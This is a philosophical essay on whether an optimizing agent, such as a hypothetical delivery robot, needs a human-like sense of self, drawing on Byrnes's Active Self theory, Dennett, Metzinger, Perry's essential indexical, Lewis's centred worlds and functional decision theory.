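Enoch disputes the claim that constitutive aims give us reasons. To answer what an optimizer needs, it is enough to make the simpler point that something can steer the world without having the constitutive aim. AIXI and robot 17 do this by definition, and calling them shmagents doesn't change how they steer. The replies about inescapability don't apply to them, because neither asks what reason it has to be an agent.

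Korsgaard's argument therefore applies, at most, to beings that can step back from their impulses and ask which to act on, and Velleman's to beings that want to understand themselves. Most adult humans seem to be both. A machine could become such a being if it began to question its own goals in this way, but it could be good at reaching its goals without questioning them.

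## The view that the human self-concept is a product of human brains

Korsgaard's nurse and Velleman's walker on Fifth Avenue both seem to contain a decider who looks over their motives and chooses which to act on. Most people feel that they contain one too. On another view, the decider is part of a model that human brains build of themselves, and the model includes it because of how those brains learn and how little they can observe of their own workings. If so, an optimizer with a different design might have an accurate self-model without a decider.

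Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a mechanism for this in *Intuitive Self-Models* (2024), a series of essays he was still revising in 2026. The series tries to explain why people believe in an inner decider, without assuming that one exists.

### How a brain comes to model itself

Byrnes starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He thinks it builds models that predict incoming data and corrects them when a prediction fails. In his view, people experience the model rather than the data. He illustrates this with a well-known animation of a dancer in silhouette. Viewers see her spin clockwise or anticlockwise, although the screen shows only a flat pattern of changing pixels. Two models fit the pattern about equally well, and each viewer's brain settles on one. Byrnes cannot make himself see her spin anticlockwise when he looks straight at her.

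A brain that only watched would need to model just the outside world. A baby who often sees cars learns to expect them when she looks at a street. As she grows up, she will also think about cars because she feels like going for a drive or is anxious about them. Nothing about streets predicts those thoughts, so her cortex has to model what goes on in her own head too. Byrnes concludes that any system is under pressure to model itself if it can start its own actions and has a general method of learning to predict. *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* makes a similar point about the theory behind Wotton's beetle. Agents are among the causes of what they sense, so a brain that models those causes needs a self-model.

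One reader asked what a brain gains by predicting its own thoughts, since worrying about cars, unlike seeing a street, does not often come just before seeing a car. Another reader suggested that the neurons involved cannot distinguish between signals that start inside and outside the head, so they learn to predict both.

None of this is specific to humans. If robot 17 learned in the same way, it would come to model its battery and its planner's four-second planning time, as an embedded agent should.

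The human self-model also represents attention. The cortex can do only about one demanding thing at a time, and Byrnes thinks people model this limit as a container, "awareness", that holds one thought at a time. Thinking about an apple is therefore different from thinking that an apple is on one's mind, which he calls a *self-reflective* thought. He says a self-reflective thought of standing up comes a fraction of a second before someone stands up intentionally, but no such thought comes before someone jumps at a loud noise.

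### From surprise to an inner decider

The decider itself comes from surprise. In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self*, Byrnes compares a rock, the static on a television screen and a live mouse. A rock stops surprising someone who has handled it for a while. She cannot predict the specks in the static, but they don't matter and she soon ignores them. She keeps paying attention to the mouse, but she keeps failing to predict where it will go. Her brain can only learn how mice usually behave and expect some surprise.

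People often treat their own reactions as properties of things, as when they call a joke funny or a film scary. Byrnes thinks they do the same with surprise, so that a mouse, for example, seems to have a source of unpredictable activity inside it, which he calls "vitalistic force". Some surprising things don't seem to have this property. Someone who watches a complicated clockwork machine may put her surprise down to not knowing how the gears fit together, just as she knows that a white shirt looks red only because a red torch is shining on it. Byrnes suggests picturing a worm as an enormous assembly of tiny machines, which for him stops it feeling alive in the same way.

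Whether something seems alive is a poor guide to whether anyone could predict its behavior. A Geiger counter's clicks sound mechanical, but according to standard physics they are unpredictable even in principle. Homer Simpson seems alive in a rerun, although he does exactly what he did last time.

"Wanting", in Byrnes's sense, combines unpredictable means with a predictable end. If we watch someone drink coffee, we cannot predict exactly how she will move her arm, but we can predict that she will end up drinking. The delivery robot's trips to the library fit the same pattern.

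A child can then apply these concepts to her own mind. Suppose she thinks of a biscuit on a high shelf. The thought has what Byrnes calls positive *valence*, meaning that it motivates her, and it sets off planning. She can't predict whether she will think of fetching a stool or asking her grandmother, but she can predict that the planning will tend to end with a biscuit. She has already learned this pattern from mice and people, so her brain models the planning as the work of something inside her that has a force of its own and wants the biscuit. Byrnes calls this the *Active Self*. He guesses that children apply the pattern to others before themselves, but he doesn't think the order matters much.

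The Active Self is narrower than the self-concept. In the sentence "I feel bad that I flew off the handle yesterday", Byrnes takes the first "I" to be closer to the Active Self and the second to mean the whole brain and body. So the Active Self explains the part of the self-concept that owns choices, but not the parts that concern a person's history, character and moral worth.

*Whodunnit?* offers a related explanation, in which intentions and actions arise together in a brain that can anticipate the results of its own processing. When one of these predictions becomes conscious, a "self system" mistakes it for a command. Robot 17 would make the same mistake if it predicted a left turn and then reported that the prediction had turned its wheels. In this explanation people mistake a prediction for a cause, whereas Byrnes thinks they assume a decider to explain a pattern.

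### Giving in to a craving

Byrnes gives the example of someone who is trying to give up smoking and knows there is a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag. The thought of smoking has positive valence, so it sets off planning. He takes everything out of the bag, gets the cigarette and puts everything back. This took several steps in the right order, so it was not an accident or a reflex. But he would hardly say he had exercised his free will. He might say he did it without thinking, or that he wasn't himself for a moment.

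Byrnes's explanation is that the smoker never had the self-reflective thought. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose the thought of smoking has a valence of 4, and the thought of himself smoking has a valence of −6 because it reminds him of his promise to quit. Suppose also that the valences add up when he has both thoughts. If he thinks only of the cigarette, the total is 4 and he keeps planning. If he also thinks of himself smoking, the total is −2 and he stops. A note in the bag reading "You promised" could therefore keep him from smoking, even if he hadn't forgotten the promise.

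The same mechanism explains why he places the wish to quit inside himself and the craving outside. When he notices that he is planning something, he also thinks of himself doing it. If that thought puts him off, the planning tends to stop. The planning he can observe for long is therefore mostly towards goals he likes to see himself pursue, and he concludes that these are what he really wants. The craving works against those goals, so it seems like an urge acting on him from outside. Byrnes hears the same difference between "I become angry sometimes" and "I am beset by anger sometimes", the second of which suggests that the speaker is trying not to be angry. According to Byrnes, the same algorithms in the brain produce both the wish to quit and the craving.

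A simpler explanation is that people disown their urges because doing so is flattering. Byrnes used to believe this, and admits that it mostly leads to the same predictions. He now prefers his own explanation, partly because of the tired person who says "Screw being 'my best self'" and goes to bed. Going to bed doesn't improve her image, yet she treats the decision as her own. This is a reasonable point, but it rests on one example, and somebody might also find it flattering to be frank about being tired.

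Robot 17 can face a similar conflict without dividing itself in this way. Suppose turning back to charge is worth 4 and going on to the library is worth 6. The robot goes on to the library, and if the numbers were reversed, it would turn back. Both numbers enter the calculation in the same way, and neither belongs to the robot more than the other does.

### How much the Active Self affects behaviour

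In *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes argues that the Active Self has much less to do with motivation than people tend to think. An empty stomach releases a hormone called ghrelin, which affects neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and these neurons make food more attractive. He believes the desire for justice depends on other neurons in the hypothalamus, perhaps a centimetre or two away, which work in basically the same way. He expects many people to find this insulting, because they think their deepest desires start with the Active Self and have no earlier cause.

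He therefore avoids the Active Self when he describes what the brain is doing. Instead of "I want to go to the zoo", he says that the idea of going to the zoo has positive valence. The Active Self is still a concept in the brain, but he thinks its role in how the brain works is no more special than that of the concept of a lithium-ion battery.

The most striking evidence comes from some people who have meditated a great deal and report that they no longer feel able to make decisions, and that life unfolds while they watch. If the Active Self produced motivation, they should do very little, but according to Byrnes, many of them were energetically writing books or pursuing tenure.

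If the meditators' reports are accurate, complex human planning can continue without a felt decider. But the reports describe private experience, and people who no longer notice a decider may still have one in their self-model. They may also be relying on habits and ambitions they formed earlier. In any case, they still need other kinds of self-image. A meditator writing a book has to know which hands are hers, and it helps if she can predict how many pages she will finish by Friday.

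Byrnes allows that self-models affect motivation through associations. The idea of driving to the beach may be attractive until it brings to mind the traffic, and thoughts about oneself can work in the same way. A person with dissociative identity disorder may make a promise in one identity and not remember it in another, so the way her self-model is divided can affect whether she keeps it. The smoker's promise also worked through an association, and Byrnes attributes much of the motivating force of such thoughts to an innate drive to win the approval of people one admires. These associations are a sizeable exception to his claim, because much of what people do depends on what they happen to remember about themselves.

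### Dennett's centre of narrative gravity

Dennett thought of the self as a useful fiction. In "The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity" (1992), he compares it to an object's centre of gravity. A physicist can use a chair's centre of gravity to work out when the chair will tip over, but it is not one of the chair's parts. Similarly, Dennett thought a self is the point around which the stories about a person's life hold together. We use it to make sense of what she does, but it would be a mistake to look for it among her neurons.

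Dennett imagines a machine that writes novels, one of which begins "Call me Gilbert". The machine's computer knows nothing about the world and is not a self, and Gilbert is only a character. He then puts the machine on wheels and gives it a camera, so that Gilbert's adventures match what happens to the machine. If someone locks it in a cupboard, it calls for help in Gilbert's name. Gilbert is now a good way to keep track of the machine, although no Gilbert inside it is writing the story. Dennett thinks that human brains also produce autobiographies without an inner author.

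One of Byrnes's readers, Dawn, describes something similar. Until August 2013, a separate process in Dawn's mind narrated every decision and used trial and error to explain why Dawn had just done something. The explanations usually made some sense, but Dawn says they were often clearly self-deceptive in extreme situations. After the narration stopped, Dawn continued to make decisions as before. Dawn's report fits Dennett's claim that a brain can act without an inner author, though it is one person's memory from years later.

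### Metzinger's unrecognized model

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues in *Being No One* (2003) that nobody has ever been or had a self, and that people instead have a model of themselves. They cannot recognize it as a model because introspection gives them access to the finished model but not to the processing that produced it. Metzinger calls such a model *transparent* because people look through it without noticing it. A person with a transparent self-model takes herself to be the thing it describes.

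Experiments on how people perceive their bodies show how this can happen. In 1998, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid volunteers' hands from view and stroked them in time with a visible rubber hand. Many volunteers seemed to feel the touch on the rubber hand, and some felt that the hand was their own, although they knew it was rubber. In 2007, Metzinger and several colleagues tried something similar with the whole body. Volunteers wore video goggles that showed their own backs a short way in front of them, while an experimenter stroked their real backs. When the stroking they saw matched what they felt, they tended to misjudge where they had been standing and moved towards the image.

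These experiments are good evidence that the brain models the body and can misjudge where it ends. They are much weaker evidence about the self that makes decisions, because a volunteer who feels that a rubber hand is her own does not come to doubt that she makes her own choices.

### Where the three disagree

Dennett, Metzinger and Byrnes agree that there is no little person in the head, but they disagree about what there is instead. Dennett thinks the self is an abstraction, so a brain scan could not find it, just as an X-ray could not find a chair's centre of gravity. Metzinger thinks the self-model is a real brain process that scientists can study, and that people mistake it for a self. Byrnes also thinks the model is real. He objects only to the Active Self, and accepts that much of the model is accurate, including many other aspects of the self.

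They also disagree about where the sense of self comes from. Dennett's narrative self depends on language, so a dog has very little of one. Metzinger's needs only a transparent model of the whole creature, which many animals without language could have. The Active Self requires a learner that finds its own planning surprising. Byrnes at first borrowed Dennett's word "homunculus" (little person) for it, but he dropped the word in January 2026, partly because the Active Self makes decisions, while the homunculus Dennett attacked mostly watches.

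The three theories therefore suggest different ways in which an optimizer might lack a human sense of self.

| Theory | What gives people a sense of self | An optimizer that would lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Telling stories about one's life | A planner that tells no stories about itself |
| Metzinger | A self-model that one cannot recognize as a model | A planner that can see how it produces its self-model |
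| Byrnes | Treating unpredictable planning as the work of an inner force | A planner that puts the surprise down to unfinished calculation |

Metzinger's theory allows for a detailed self-model without the human experience of being a self. If robot 17 could trace every line of its self-description to the sensor readings it came from, the robot might use the description as a model of one delivery robot without feeling that it was somebody.

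Byrnes's theory is less clear about machines. He points out that the only reliable way to find out what an algorithm as complex as human decision-making will decide is to run it, because the brain would already use any shortcut that existed. This applies to any capable planner, so robot 17 would also be unable to foresee its route before working it out. The way people explain their surprise at their own decisions may be peculiar to them. They cannot inspect their neurons, they feel surprise as a bodily jolt, and they grow up among other people and animals. Robot 17 could instead record that its planner needs another two seconds.

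### How the sense of self varies

If the decider is part of a learned model, people who learn differently should have different deciders. One sign that they do is that people locate it in different parts of the body. Most of Byrnes's readers probably feel that they decide things in their heads, but the Roman poet Lucretius placed the mind firmly in the middle of the chest, which suggests that people don't simply feel where their brains are. Byrnes also found support for a claim that Japanese tradition places the self below the navel, though he found the descriptions hard to follow. He took the claim from Keith Johnstone's 1979 book on improvised theatre, which also mentions the "Witla Indians", a people Byrnes could not trace.

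Byrnes also cites Dennett's story "Where Am I?", in which surgeons move Dennett's brain to a tank and connect it to his body by radio. Dennett looks at the brain through the glass and tries to think of himself as floating in the tank, but cannot. In Byrnes's view, people mostly learn from their culture where the self is located. For example, when his son was barely three, the boy's class sang a song about a man who has one head "so that he can think".

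These examples suggest that people learn where to place the decider. They do not show that people could learn to have no decider, since everyone in them places it somewhere. The meditators and some of Byrnes's readers are better evidence for that possibility.

### Readers who do not recognize the description

One reader, Linda, had already seen a draft of the essay and still found it very strange. She thinks of herself as a mostly unified self, but she did not recognize the inner figure that Byrnes described and at first thought it must be a metaphor. Dawn could not find the figure either. Dawn observes ideas coming up and something calmly ranking them, and then the top one happens. In most everyday situations, Dawn finds nothing between the ranking and the action, where a decider should appear.

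Byrnes responded by deleting a paragraph about how his own body sometimes felt like a machine that the inner figure operated. He also chose the name "Active Self" because it assumes less about what people experience. He still thinks nearly everyone should recognize the narrower idea, since anyone who believes in willpower must believe in something that exercises it.

This reply is not very convincing, because a grammatical subject need not refer to anything, as with "it" in "it is raining". Dawn could similarly talk about using willpower without having a concept of an inner thing that uses it. But reports from a handful of readers who chose to comment do not show how common their experience is. Byrnes also attributes the Active Self only to a "conventional" self-model, which he thinks most of his readers share. The reports therefore do not refute his mechanism, though they are a reason to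 doubt that it is as widespread as he supposes.

### The thin experimental support

Byrnes relies mainly on introspection, everyday speech and other people's reports. He says he usually starts without a plausible explanation for a psychological fact and tries to find even one that fits what he knows about brains and algorithms. This is a sensible way to look for a hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out other explanations he hasn't thought of.

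One reader questioned the step from surprise to vitalistic force. Byrnes had recently watched a vet put down his dog, and said he would describe what disappeared as something like a life-force, and certainly not as unpredictability. The reader answered that someone who knew only that brains project surprise onto objects would not have predicted a feeling of life-force, and suggested that people may instead have a ready-made template for minds, which includes emotions, memories and beliefs and is triggered by purposeful movement. Byrnes replied that people who see a cockroach run across the floor think of it as alive and wanting to hide, but may be surprised to learn that it can remember anything. He conceded that his theory did not really predict these feelings, since he already knew that people had them.

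Another reader described a thermostat that could help test the theory. It keeps a room within a certain temperature range but varies the temperature chaotically inside that range, so its end is predictable but its means are not. If people who watched its display began to feel that it was alive, that would support Byrnes. If they felt nothing, he could reply that room temperature is not exciting enough, because he thinks vitalistic force also depends on bodily arousal. A fair test would therefore have to vary arousal and unpredictability separately. Even a positive result would only cover how people see other things, and applying it to the Active Self would require a separate test.

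### A simplified model of something real

Even if Byrnes is right about how people acquire the Active Self, it could be a simplified picture of something real. One reader made this point with the example of an aeroplane wing, which exists even though it is not among the basic ingredients of physics. The reader suggested that the brain could contain systems that exert executive control, even if they are not ghostly and have no single location. Willpower is a plausible example. *How Is Willpower Possible?* describes it as a set of mental processes that weaken, suppress or block one's own desires. The smoker would have used some of these processes if he had left the cigarette in the bag.

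Byrnes agrees that the things people explain with the Active Self are real and need an explanation. He denies only that there is an entity whose unpredictable wanting has no earlier cause. He compares trying to imagine such an entity with a deterministic mechanism underneath to trying to imagine a square circle.

But a model can be wrong about an important property and still be a model of something. Byrnes's own example is Aristotle, who wrongly thought the sun was unblemished and attached to a transparent rotating sphere, but was still thinking about the sun. Likewise, the smoker could be wrong that nothing causes his decisions but right that something in him can hold back a craving. The Active Self corresponds to nothing only if being uncaused is essential to it. Byrnes treats it as essential, but many people accept that their upbringing shaped their choices and still say that they chose.

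The boundary between desires and urges also reflects a real difference. Byrnes says that planning becomes far more powerful when someone can think about herself pursuing the goal without being put off, because she can then also plan how to direct her own attention. The smoker can plan to quit, for instance, by arranging not to be near his father's bag. He can hardly plan to give in as carefully, because thinking about giving in makes him want to stop.

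The word "wanting" also describes something real. Robot 17 passed Yudkowsky's test for an optimizer because its end was predictable even though its means were not. If we drop the idea that wanting has no cause, the word becomes a short and accurate description of a planner, and robot 17 could apply it to itself. Before its planner had found a route, it could predict that the parcel would probably reach the library. This prediction would be a small self-model, and robot 17 could rely on it when promising a delivery time, without supposing that anything inside it had made an uncaused choice.

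## What a self-image must contain to explain an agent's decisions

A dispatcher and robot 17 can predict equally well that the robot will be late, but only the robot can respond by turning its wheels faster. To explain why it speeds up, we may need something that the dispatcher's forecast leaves out. Philosophers have tried to identify it since the 1960s, mostly with stories about people who know a fact about themselves without realizing it is about them.

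### The shopper and the two gods

The best-known story comes from *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979). Perry was following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went round the counter. Finally he realized that he was the shopper, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his cart.

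We might explain why Perry stopped by saying that he came to believe that John Perry was making a mess. But he could have believed this and kept walking if he had forgotten his name. The explanation works only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the word "I". Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are *indexicals*: what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls an indexical essential if the explanation fails when we replace it with another expression for the same thing.

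Referring to the right person is not enough either. Suppose the shopper saw himself in a mirror at the end of the aisle and took the reflection for somebody else. He could truly say "He is making a mess", but he would walk faster to catch the man. Beliefs about time work the same way. A professor may know all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but he gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

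Perry's solution is to separate what a person believes from the state she is in when she believes it. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, and we can expect each to look in her own cart. But each has a belief about a different person. Anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, although he already knew everything about what the world is like.

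Lewis argues that even if the gods knew which possible world they lived in, neither would know which god he is. Someone could object that the gods are missing a fact about their world, because there may be another world exactly like theirs except that the gods have changed places, and neither god knows which world is his. But a god who learns that he lives in the original world still knows of two mountains there, and he could be on either.

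The gods lack information about which *centred world* they are in. A centred world is a possible world together with one marked individual in it. Lewis takes the idea from W. V. Quine, who described a cat running from a dog and hoping to reach a roof. A possible world might contain one such cat on a roof and another just like it in a dog's jaws. The cat wants to be the one on the roof, but it neither wants nor fears that world as a whole.

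Lewis thinks decision theory needs very little revision to allow for this. The agent assigns probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds, and then calculates as before.

### Two robots on one map

Suppose robots 17 and 23 are identical and have just restarted outside the library with their cameras off. Each has a complete map of the campus, which shows robot 17 at the north door and robot 23 at the south door. The ramp is to the left of robot 17 and to the right of robot 23. Each robot assigns a utility of 10 to delivering its parcel and 0 to ending up in a flower bed.

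| | This is robot 17 | This is robot 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | parcel arrives (10) | flower bed (0) |
| Turn right | flower bed (0) | parcel arrives (10) |

Each column describes the same campus but with a different robot marked. If a robot gives each column a probability of one half, both turns have an expected utility of 5. Adding the serial number of every bolt to the map would not change these values. If the robot learns that it is robot 17, turning left has a utility of 10, so this self-locating information is worth 5.

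Now suppose the cameras come on and one robot sees a blue door. The map shows a blue door only in front of robot 17, so the robot can work out where it is. Lewis makes a similar point about an amnesiac lost in a library who reads, among other things, a biography of himself. The books can help him find out who he is only because he can also see what is around him.

The camera helps a planner steer only if it belongs to the same robot as the wheels. If a technician had crossed the radio links, so that the planner received robot 17's pictures but drove robot 23's wheels, a left turn based on those pictures would send robot 23 into the flower bed. The self-image therefore has to connect one robot's sensors and motors to that robot's place on the map.

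Some philosophers think such cases are only examples of an older puzzle from Gottlob Frege. A person can believe that the evening star is bright and doubt that the morning star is, because she doesn't know that both are Venus. Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information can solve Frege's puzzle but cannot by itself solve the puzzle about oneself. The robot example supports their reply. The stargazer could learn what she needs to know from an astronomy book, but a robot couldn't learn which dot it is from anything we added to a shared map.

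### Whether the tie must be a belief

A robot may not need a belief of the form "I am robot 17". Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, argue that an agent can act without any first-person belief. Their example is François, who is about to be shot. He believes that François is in danger, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks under the table. So François ducks. They consider this a complete explanation, although it doesn't contain the word "I".

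Cappelen and Dever also describe how to build an agent that works without first-person beliefs. Robbie the Robot has a map centred on the middle of the Earth, on which Robbie is just another object, labelled "R". When Robbie's program requires a book to be on the table, it finds the book nearest to R, runs the motors that close the gap between R and the book, and then moves the book. If Robbie has a set of target maps as goals, it can start such tasks without an order. Cappelen and Dever see no reason to deny that this is action, and one possible case is enough to refute the claim that all action needs first-person belief.

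Those who doubt that an agent needs a self-image to act think their opponents confuse being in the right relation to something with representing that relation. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player has to run so that a certain quantity stays constant, but he doesn't need any beliefs about that quantity. Similarly, an agent has to move its own limbs, but perhaps it doesn't have to represent them as its own.

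The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* describes a reply by Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre. Suppose Anais, standing nearby, has the same beliefs and desires about François as he does, but he ducks and she runs for help. Their shared attitudes cannot explain why they act differently. The natural explanation is that François also believes that he himself is François.

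Cappelen and Dever can explain the difference by what each person can do. In their Action Inventory Model, an agent has a stock of actions it can perform, and an intention leads to action only when it matches something in the stock. Both people may intend that François duck, but only François can perform that action.

The model works for Anais, but it gives the wrong result for a François who has forgotten who he is. He still wants François to be safe, and ducking is still among his available actions, so according to the model he should duck. A real person would probably look around for François and shout a warning. This case doesn't refute Cappelen and Dever, who offer the model only as one way action could work, but it does suggest that people rely on something more.

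Robbie also has self-locating information outside the map, in its program and wiring. The map represents R like any other object, but the program measures every distance from R, and its wires lead to R's limbs. If a programmer replaced R with the label of the robot next to it, Robbie would reach for books that were not there.

Molyneux and Teller, in *Modeling De Se Belief*, describe a design between wiring and belief. Their agent keeps a file on each object it knows about, and one file is headed "Designated Agent". When the agent concludes that someone should do something, it checks whether that individual's file is linked to the Designated Agent file. If it is, the agent sends the instruction inward and carries it out; otherwise, it sends the instruction out over a public broadcasting system.

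Suppose robot 17 has a dented lid and concludes that the robot with the dented lid should stop. If it has not linked its file on the dented robot to its Designated Agent file, it broadcasts a request to stop and drives on, like the shopper chasing his reflection. It stops once it links the two files.

Molyneux and Teller conclude that we call a belief first-personal because of its place in the mechanism that triggers action. They think philosophers have often reversed this explanation by saying that a belief triggers action because it has a special first-person character. They complain that Lewis, who analyses all belief as ascribing properties to oneself, never explains what self-ascription is. By their account, Perry later accepted that the function matters more than the word, since a child who calls herself Eloise can use her name as other people use "I". Perry still maintains in *Are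 There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that essential indexicals exist in the sense he originally meant.

Part of this dispute is verbal. Cappelen and Dever say they would agree that action requires first-person beliefs if "first-person beliefs" meant whatever beliefs suffice for action, but they would find that claim uninteresting. A more useful question is when an agent's wiring is enough for it to act without first-person beliefs.

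Suppose a fault swaps the position signals of robots 17 and 23, so that robot 17 steers by robot 23's dot. If the link between robot and dot is hardwired, robot 17 will keep driving into things until somebody repairs it. To recover by itself, it has to notice that the dot stays still when its wheels turn, consider that its own dot may be a different one, and change the link. A state that can be mistaken, responds to evidence and combines with other information to guide action is very much like a belief. So hardwiring is enough while the link stays correct or somebody else maintains it, but an agent that has to correct the link itself needs something closer to a belief.

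Salje argues in *The Essential Non-Indexical* that agents also depend on thinking of themselves in ways that don't use indexicals such as "I" and "here", and that the debate about indexicals has neglected this. A robot that draws every map with itself at the centre can avoid a lamp post, but unless it can identify itself as robot 17, it has no reason to respond when the dispatcher calls robot 17 back to the depot.

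### Options and goals

To choose, an agent must know which actions are available to it as well as where it is. If robot 17 knows its location and what it wants but not which movements it can make, the robot has no acts to compare using the expected-utility formula.

In the 2008 essay "Possibility and Could-ness", Yudkowsky describes a simple planning program. It labels the situations it can reach from the present one through some series of actions, compares them, and acts to bring about the best one. Yudkowsky takes "could" to be this kind of label. Robot 17 may be a deterministic machine that was always going to take the road, but it has to label both the road and the footbridge as reachable before it can compare them. The label on the footbridge is accurate as long as the robot would cross if the comparison favored the footbridge.

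Saying that the robot could take a route is different from predicting that it will. If the planner replaced "could" with "will", it would have only one route to consider, which is how the agent in the five-and-ten problem gets into trouble.

Cappelen and Dever describe a demigod, Semiramis, who doesn't keep track of what she can do. She can put a beer on the table by intending to, but she can't put a biscuit on the sideboard that way. She intends whatever she likes, and some of it happens. This works for her because she loses nothing when she fails. Robot 17 would lose time and charge with each failed attempt, and it could get stuck on the library steps if it wrongly listed them as an option. It therefore needs a list of options that roughly matches what its body can do, but an engineer could supply this as a list of routes without describing the body.

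Similarly, a planner needs goals but can often do without a description of them. If we delete robot 17's utility function, every route scores the same and the robot has no reason to prefer the library to the river. If we delete only its description of that function, the planner still gets a value of 10 for a morning delivery and chooses as before. The description becomes useful when the robot has to predict its own later choices or tell a dispatcher what it will do.

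Some goals involve the agent itself, though. Molyneux and Teller imagine that Perry works for a lottery and posts the winnings to a Mr Perry without realizing that he is the winner. If he had realized, he might have posted the same envelope to the same address, but his goal would have been to enrich himself, not a stranger. Robot 17 doesn't need to represent itself to have the goal that a particular parcel reach the library. But if its goal is to deliver whichever parcel it is carrying, that goal must be tied to the right robot.

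### A choice computed in two places

It is harder to say whether an agent must represent its own decision procedure. In the usual route problem, robot 17 only has to run its planner, and a description of the planner would not change the result. The description matters when another agent runs the same planner.

Suppose robots 17 and 23 arrive at opposite ends of a narrow bridge. Each now optimizes only for its own deliveries, and each can wait or push on. They run the same program on the same data and cannot communicate. The payoffs, with robot 17's listed first, form a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever the other does, each robot does better by pushing on, but both do worse if both push on than if both wait.

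| | Robot 23 waits | Robot 23 pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 17 waits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Robot 17 pushes on | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose robot 17's self-image covers only its body. It knows which wheels and which battery are its own, and it treats robot 23 as a separate machine whose move doesn't depend on its decision. If it gives robot 23 a probability $p$ of waiting, the expected utilities are

$$EU(\text{wait})=3p \qquad EU(\text{push on})=5p+1(1-p)=1+4p$$

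Pushing on is better by $1+p$, whatever $p$ is. Robot 23 makes the same calculation, so both push on and get 1.

Now suppose robot 17 also knows that the same program chooses both robots' moves. It no longer considers the outcomes in which the robots do different things, because the program always gives the same answer to the same question. Waiting leads to 3 and pushing on leads to 1, so robot 17 waits, and so does robot 23.

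This is the reasoning of *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in a 2017 paper. They think an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the function it computes, everywhere that function is computed. The agent therefore needs a self-model that describes its decision procedure and identifies where else that procedure runs. A centred world isn't enough because it marks only one individual, while robot 17's choice is made at both ends of the bridge.

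One objection is that robot 17 needs much less than this. On Jeffrey's reading of expected utility, its own move is evidence about robot 23's move. If its records show that the two robots always make the same move, it can wait without knowing why they match. An imperfect match can also be enough. If robot 23 makes the same move as robot 17 with probability $q$, whichever move robot 17 makes, the expected score is $3q$ for waiting and $q+5(1-q)=5-4q$ for pushing on. Waiting is better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

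But a record of which events match an agent's choices does not show why they match. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. On a simple version of Jeffrey's reading, a person who enjoys smoking should abstain because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion. Functional decision theory lets her smoke, since her choice has no part in producing the lesion. To apply the theory, she needs to know that the correlation comes from a bodily condition and not from a second copy of her reasoning, so her self-model must also include an explanation of why her choices match other events.

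Others reject the conclusion about the bridge. On Savage's reading, robot 17 should push on, because nothing it does can affect robot 23 in time. William MacAskill objected in 2019 that it may be unclear whether two machines run the same function. He imagined a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever a familiar one would leave it out. Whether the two calculators do the same calculation seems to depend on how people read the signs.

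Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what would follow if a function gave a different output. Robot 17 has to consider what would happen if its program returned "push on", although it may be a mathematical fact that the program returns "wait".

Whether an agent needs this self-model to choose well is disputed. The case for it is strongest when exact copies of an agent are common, as they could be among programs. A person rarely meets anyone who will certainly reason as she does, so she loses less by thinking of her decision as happening in only one body.

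### Knowing how reliable one is

Suppose robot 17's camera reads the sign at the footbridge as "open". As in the first route example, the bridge is open with probability 0.4, and an open bridge is worth 10, a closed one 0 and the road 5. A robot that assumes the reading is correct scores the footbridge 10 and heads for it.

But the lens is dirty. The camera reads "open" 80 per cent of the time when the bridge is open and 60 per cent of the time when it is closed. The probability that the bridge is open, given this reading, is

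$$\frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.6}=\frac{0.32}{0.68}\approx0.47$$

The footbridge therefore scores about 4.7, and the robot should take the road. Without information about its camera, it makes the wrong choice.

The robot could store this information as a fact about the bridge: a reading of "open" leaves a 47 per cent chance of getting across. This would work until somebody cleaned the lens. A robot that attributes the errors to its camera can be more careful about kerbs, which it sees through the same lens, and can revise the figure after the lens is cleaned. So an agent can often do without an explicit record of its own reliability, but a self-model lets it apply one discovery about itself to many choices.

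### What an observer needs

Someone watching robot 17 may need different information than the robot does. From the 1970s on, Dennett developed the idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation and expect it to act on them. Dennett mentions a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This usefully described how the program played, although nothing in the program stated such a rule.

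An observer can explain an agent's decision using beliefs that the agent does not store anywhere, and can refer to the agent by name. Cappelen and Dever's explanation of why François ducked sounds complete partly because we already know that François's decisions move François's legs. Since we supply that connection ourselves, the explanation doesn't show whether François also has to represent it.

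But an observer sometimes has to include the agent's self-image. If she records only that the shopper believes the man in the mirror is making a mess, she cannot predict whether the shopper will speed up or stop. She also has to record whether he knows that the man is himself. A practical rule for the intentional stance is therefore to ascribe a self-image when leaving it out makes the predictions worse.

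Sometimes only the observer needs the self-image. Suppose engineers realize that their robots will keep meeting copies of themselves, and give them all the rule "wait at narrow bridges". An observer has to mention that the robots share a program to explain why the fleet does well, but each robot only has to follow the rule.

### How well people explain their own choices

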